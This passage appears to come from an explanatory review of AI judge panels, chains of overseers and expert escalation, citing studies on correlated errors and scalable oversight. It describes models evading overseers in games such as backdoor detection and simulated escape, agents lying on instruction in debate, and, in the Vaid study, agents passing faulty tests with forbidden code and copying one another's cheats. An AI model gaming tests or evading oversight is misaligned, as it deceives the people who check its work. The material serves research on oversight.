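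Longer trading, instructions to plan ahead, a summary of earlier results and public comments made no measurable difference to accuracy. The traders could have used the comments to share what they knew and settle every question, but they had a financial reason to keep their information private and often did.

A trader on their last turn no longer has that reason to hold back, yet traders 1 and 2 did not become more open on their last turns. Openness increased in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in nine-round markets, where no trader finishes in round 6. Galanis takes this as a sign that the models were not planning across rounds. That would suit market making, which needs an adversary that does not plan. But these models were only given instructions, and training on rewards could teach them to plan. Newer models may also cope better with the very hard version.

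Adding traders helps little if they all make the same mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten AI agents traded on sets of 50 questions and tended to be right together on easy questions and wrong together on hard ones. If any two traders' errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten traders' forecasts would reduce the error only about as much as averaging 1.8 independent ones.

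## Panels, chains and escalation among AI judges

As with AI traders, adding more AI judges helps little when they all make the same mistakes. This matters to an organiser who hopes to consult people less often by using many AI judges. The organiser might have several judges vote on each case, have each model oversee a slightly stronger one, or have a cheap judge settle the cases where its confidence is high and pass the rest on.

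### When more votes help

The mathematical argument for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose an odd number of judges, n, decide independently between two answers, and each is right with probability p. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, adding up every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

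For five judges who are each right 70% of the time, this is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

A majority vote of fifteen such judges would be right 95% of the time. Under the *majority-vote theorem*, accuracy approaches 100% as more judges join, provided that p, each judge's chance of being right, is above one half. If p is below one half, adding judges makes the majority less accurate, as happens with a human jury when an argument fools most people.

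The theorem requires independent judges. If each judge's score has variance σ² and any two scores have a correlation of r, the average of n scores has variance

rσ² + (1 − r)σ² ÷ n

Adding judges to a panel reduces only the variance from errors they don't share. If the correlation between judges' errors is 0.4, the average of five scores has 52% of a single judge's variance, compared with 20% if the errors were independent. At that correlation, no panel can get below 40%.

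Errors can be correlated because some questions mislead almost everyone. Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time on three-quarters of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest. Each judge is right 70% of the time overall, and a majority vote of five is right only 75% of the time. A panel of 500 would do hardly any better, since it would get nearly all the misleading questions wrong.

### Panels that share their errors

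Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, had 16 small open models judge whether another model's answers were correct, given a reference answer. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time over 64,824 judgements. Of the ten possible panels of three drawn from the five best judges, the best scored 89.61%, a gain of 0.06 points, and the worst scored 88.82%. If the members of the best panel had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 97% of the time. The actual gain is too small to distinguish from chance, and picking the best panel after seeing the results inflates it.

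A panel can also do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but it was often outvoted. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

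*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges such a panel is worth. The errors of nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the panel equivalent to

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, where independent judges would all have failed on fewer than one. With this much correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges.

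Choosing models from different companies only partly protects a panel against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Replacing weak judges with better ones may therefore make a panel less diverse.

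Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of judges that check the same claims. If the judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of r, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In one of the study's tests, which read each model's verdict from its internal activity, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Two judges that each accept 10% of false claims would both accept 1% of them if their errors were independent. That share would rise to 4.2% with the same-family correlation and 3.3% with the different-family one.

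Pairing judges from different families barely helped. Both judges accepted 8.9% of false claims in mixed pairs, compared with 9.8% in same-family pairs. Under a second way of reading the verdicts, the rates were 8.9% for mixed pairs and 8.4% for same-family pairs. A judge from another family may repeat fewer of its partner's mistakes but make more mistakes overall.

An organiser can find some shared errors without an expert by asking the judges about each claim and its opposite. If two judges both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger, they must both be wrong about the same claim. Gorbett and colleagues found that this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the models' shared errors. It misses errors where both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

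### Judges that influence one another

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested AI panels as well as human juries. Carro and colleagues instructed each AI judge to hold a right or wrong general belief about the topic. Half of the panels had a majority with the right belief, so accuracy started near 50%. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, majority votes were correct 50.5% of the time before the debate and 53.8% after it, and confidence-weighted votes went from 52.5% to 55.3%. Neither change was statistically significant, and expanding the panels to seven judges did not significantly improve final accuracy.

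Requiring the judges to discuss the case and agree lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. When agreement was optional, the judges still tended to conform. A judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time.

Panels of seven that mixed models and personas did benefit from discussion, improving from 58% to 64%. The experiment can't show whether mixing models or mixing personas caused the improvement, and it did not test voting with mixed panels. The judges' beliefs also came from instructions, so their answers may partly reflect obedience.

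Laddha and colleagues had small AI judges criticise one another's verdicts for up to five rounds. The best of these panels was right 87.0% of the time, 0.8 percentage points less than the same model judging alone. The researchers suggest that a judge that was right can switch to a wrong verdict when another judge states it confidently.

A much larger study shows how strongly AI agents can influence one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test, which they could pass only by writing code that their instructions forbade. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted".

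Cheating spread even though an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that saw the cheats in the shared record, 59 went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Models differed a great deal, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

These agents were doing the work rather than judging it, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But judges that read one another's verdicts can copy in a similar way, so an organiser can't assume that their votes are independent. Keeping the judges apart until they have voted takes no extra work.

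Using a fresh judge for each case may also help. When agents continued to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted on the first problem broke the rule, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it broke the rule 39% of the time.

### A chain of overseers

In a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees an even stronger one. A person would need to vouch only for the first model. Engels et al. call this *nested scalable oversight* and estimate how often it would succeed.

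They treat each link as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to get past it, and rate both with *Elo scores*, a system from chess. If the overseer's score is G and the other model's is H, the overseer wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer whose score equals its opponent's wins half the time, and one who is 400 points behind wins one time in 11. Each model has separate scores for overseeing and for evading oversight. The researchers compared these with the model's general ability, measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. In their proposed law, skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once extra ability brings no further benefit.

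Every link must hold, so the chance of success is the product of the chances for each link. A longer chain narrows the gap at each link but adds more links that can fail. Suppose the final model is 800 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, and skill at both roles rises point for point with general ability. The chance of success then depends on whether overseeing is easier than evading for models of equal ability:

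| Links in the chain | Overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal ability | Neither role has an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 9% | Under 0.1% |

In the four-link chain with the advantage, each overseer is 200 points behind in general ability but 200 points ahead in the game. Each wins 76% of the time, so the chance that all four win is 0.76⁴, or about 33%. With 20 links, each overseer wins 89% of the time, but the chance of winning all 20 games is back to 9%. Without the advantage, every overseer is more likely to lose than to win, and a single link is best.

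In the debate game, the overseer is the judge. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge, which favours the overseer. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, while on a fourth neither side's performance changed much with capability.

For a total gap of 400 points, the researchers estimate that the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by flipping a coin. Their estimates for the other games are 13.5% for Mafia (a game of hidden roles), 10.0% for detecting backdoors in code and 9.4% for preventing a simulated escape.

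These estimates come from models available by early 2025, which played deceptive roles because the researchers told them to. The calculation also assumes the links fail independently. If the same trick would defeat every overseer, the links tend to fail together, and the chance that they all hold is higher than the product, up to 76% in the four-link example. In a real chain, one link's result may also affect the next in ways the games did not test.

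### Sending doubtful cases to an expert

An AI judge that usually has low confidence when it is wrong can settle the easy cases and save an expert's time for the rest. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with JEV, a commercial model that returns a verdict and its probability but no explanation. GPT-6 Astra stood in for the expert. JEV costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgements, and GPT-6 costs about $12. The researchers accepted JEV's verdict when its confidence was at least 90%. Otherwise, they used the verdict GPT-6 gave without seeing JEV's.

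The main task was to choose the better of two responses. JEV decided 68.5% of the 1,610 pairs, and the 31.5% that went to GPT-6 included 85% of the pairs JEV got wrong. The combined system was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 90.9% for JEV alone and 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much as GPT-6. It could beat GPT-6 because the two judges got some different pairs wrong.

Suppose a human expert who is always right has time to check 315 of 1,000 verdicts. At JEV's error rate, 91 of the 1,000 are wrong.

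| Cases the expert checks | Errors corrected | Errors left | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 315 | 29 | 62 | 93.8% |
| The 315 with the lowest confidence | 77 | 14 | 98.6% |

If the expert can check fewer cases, most errors go uncorrected even when those cases are well chosen. Across 4,850 judgements from three public tests, the 4% in which JEV was least confident contained 17% of its errors. An expert who checked only those would find about 45 errors per 100 cases, compared with 11 in a random sample.

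Escalation is weak against errors the judge makes confidently, because they never reach the expert. JEV was right 85.4% of the time when the two responses had similar styles, but only 76.6% when the wrong response was the more elaborate one. Even when JEV was at least 90% confident, it was wrong on 7.9% of these harder pairs, compared with 1.5% of pairs in which the better response was also the more elaborate. On 200 free-form answers with no reference text, JEV agreed with human labels 53.5% of the time, yet its average confidence was 91%. Its confidence on those answers did not distinguish wrong verdicts from right ones, so no confidence threshold would have helped.

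Training against such a judge could make the problem worse, because polished wrong answers would be rewarded without being sent to the expert. If the judge were confident in all 91 of its errors in the example, having the expert check the 315 least confident verdicts would correct none of them, whereas checking a random 315 would still correct about 29. An organiser could therefore reserve, say, 50 of the expert's cases for a random audit of confident verdicts. The expert should find about one error if 2% of confident verdicts are wrong, and about five if the rate rises to 10%.

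The right threshold also depends on the task. Li and colleagues simulated choosing a threshold from about 100 cases with known answers. When they based the choice on the best estimate of accuracy, the combined system was more than two percentage points less accurate than GPT-6 about 45% of the time. A stricter rule, which also allowed for the small sample, reduced this to about 5%. On two new sets of harder questions, JEV alone was right only 76.1% of the time, and the stricter rule sent 74% of the cases to GPT-6. The combined system matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2% but saved only a quarter of the cost.

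Using an AI model as the expert brings back the problem of shared errors. On one difficult test, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors and repeated the other 15. When JEV was completely confident, GPT-6 and JEV were either both right or both wrong on all but two of 2,332 items.

Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key. A person reviewed 26 factual answers that both judges had supposedly got wrong, and for 24 of them the evidence did not support the key. Agreement between the two AI judges could not have shown whether the judges or the key was wrong. The researchers did not test a final stage of human review.

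### Rewarding truth over deception

Most of these studies measure how often the judge is right. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that this can be misleading. Suppose a judge believes whatever an AI agent tells it. If the agent tells the truth 90% of the time, the judge is right 90% of the time, even though it would believe a liar just as readily and so provides no oversight.

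They propose measuring the *agent score difference*, which is how much better an agent scores by arguing for the true answer than for the false one:

log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after the agent has argued for it. In a separate run, the agent argues for the false answer, and p(false) is the probability that the judge then gives to that answer, so the two don't have to add up to 1. The difference in their natural logarithms is about 0.29 if they are 80% and 60%, and zero for the judge who believes everything.

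In a small experiment, agents argued about 100 school mathematics problems before GPT-4o mini. Some of the agents had a calculator, which the judge did not. The researchers scored the results with squared errors instead of logarithms, which gives a scale from −2 to 2:

| Scheme | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 |
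| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

In consultancy, the judge could question the adviser, yet this gave the truth much less of an advantage than reading a single argument did. Consultancy is therefore a weak baseline for debate, and debate's lead over the judge alone was only about 0.15. The ranking is tentative because it rests on 100 questions and one judge. The agents also lied on instruction, and a model with its own intent to deceive might argue differently.

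The measure could also be used to compare panels, chains and escalation, but an average can hide rare failures. If the judge gives a truthful agent 90% and a liar 10% on all 100 questions, the average difference is 2.20. If the judge reverses those figures on one question, the average falls only to 2.15, yet an agent would gain by lying on that question. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore suggest also examining the worst cases in future tests.
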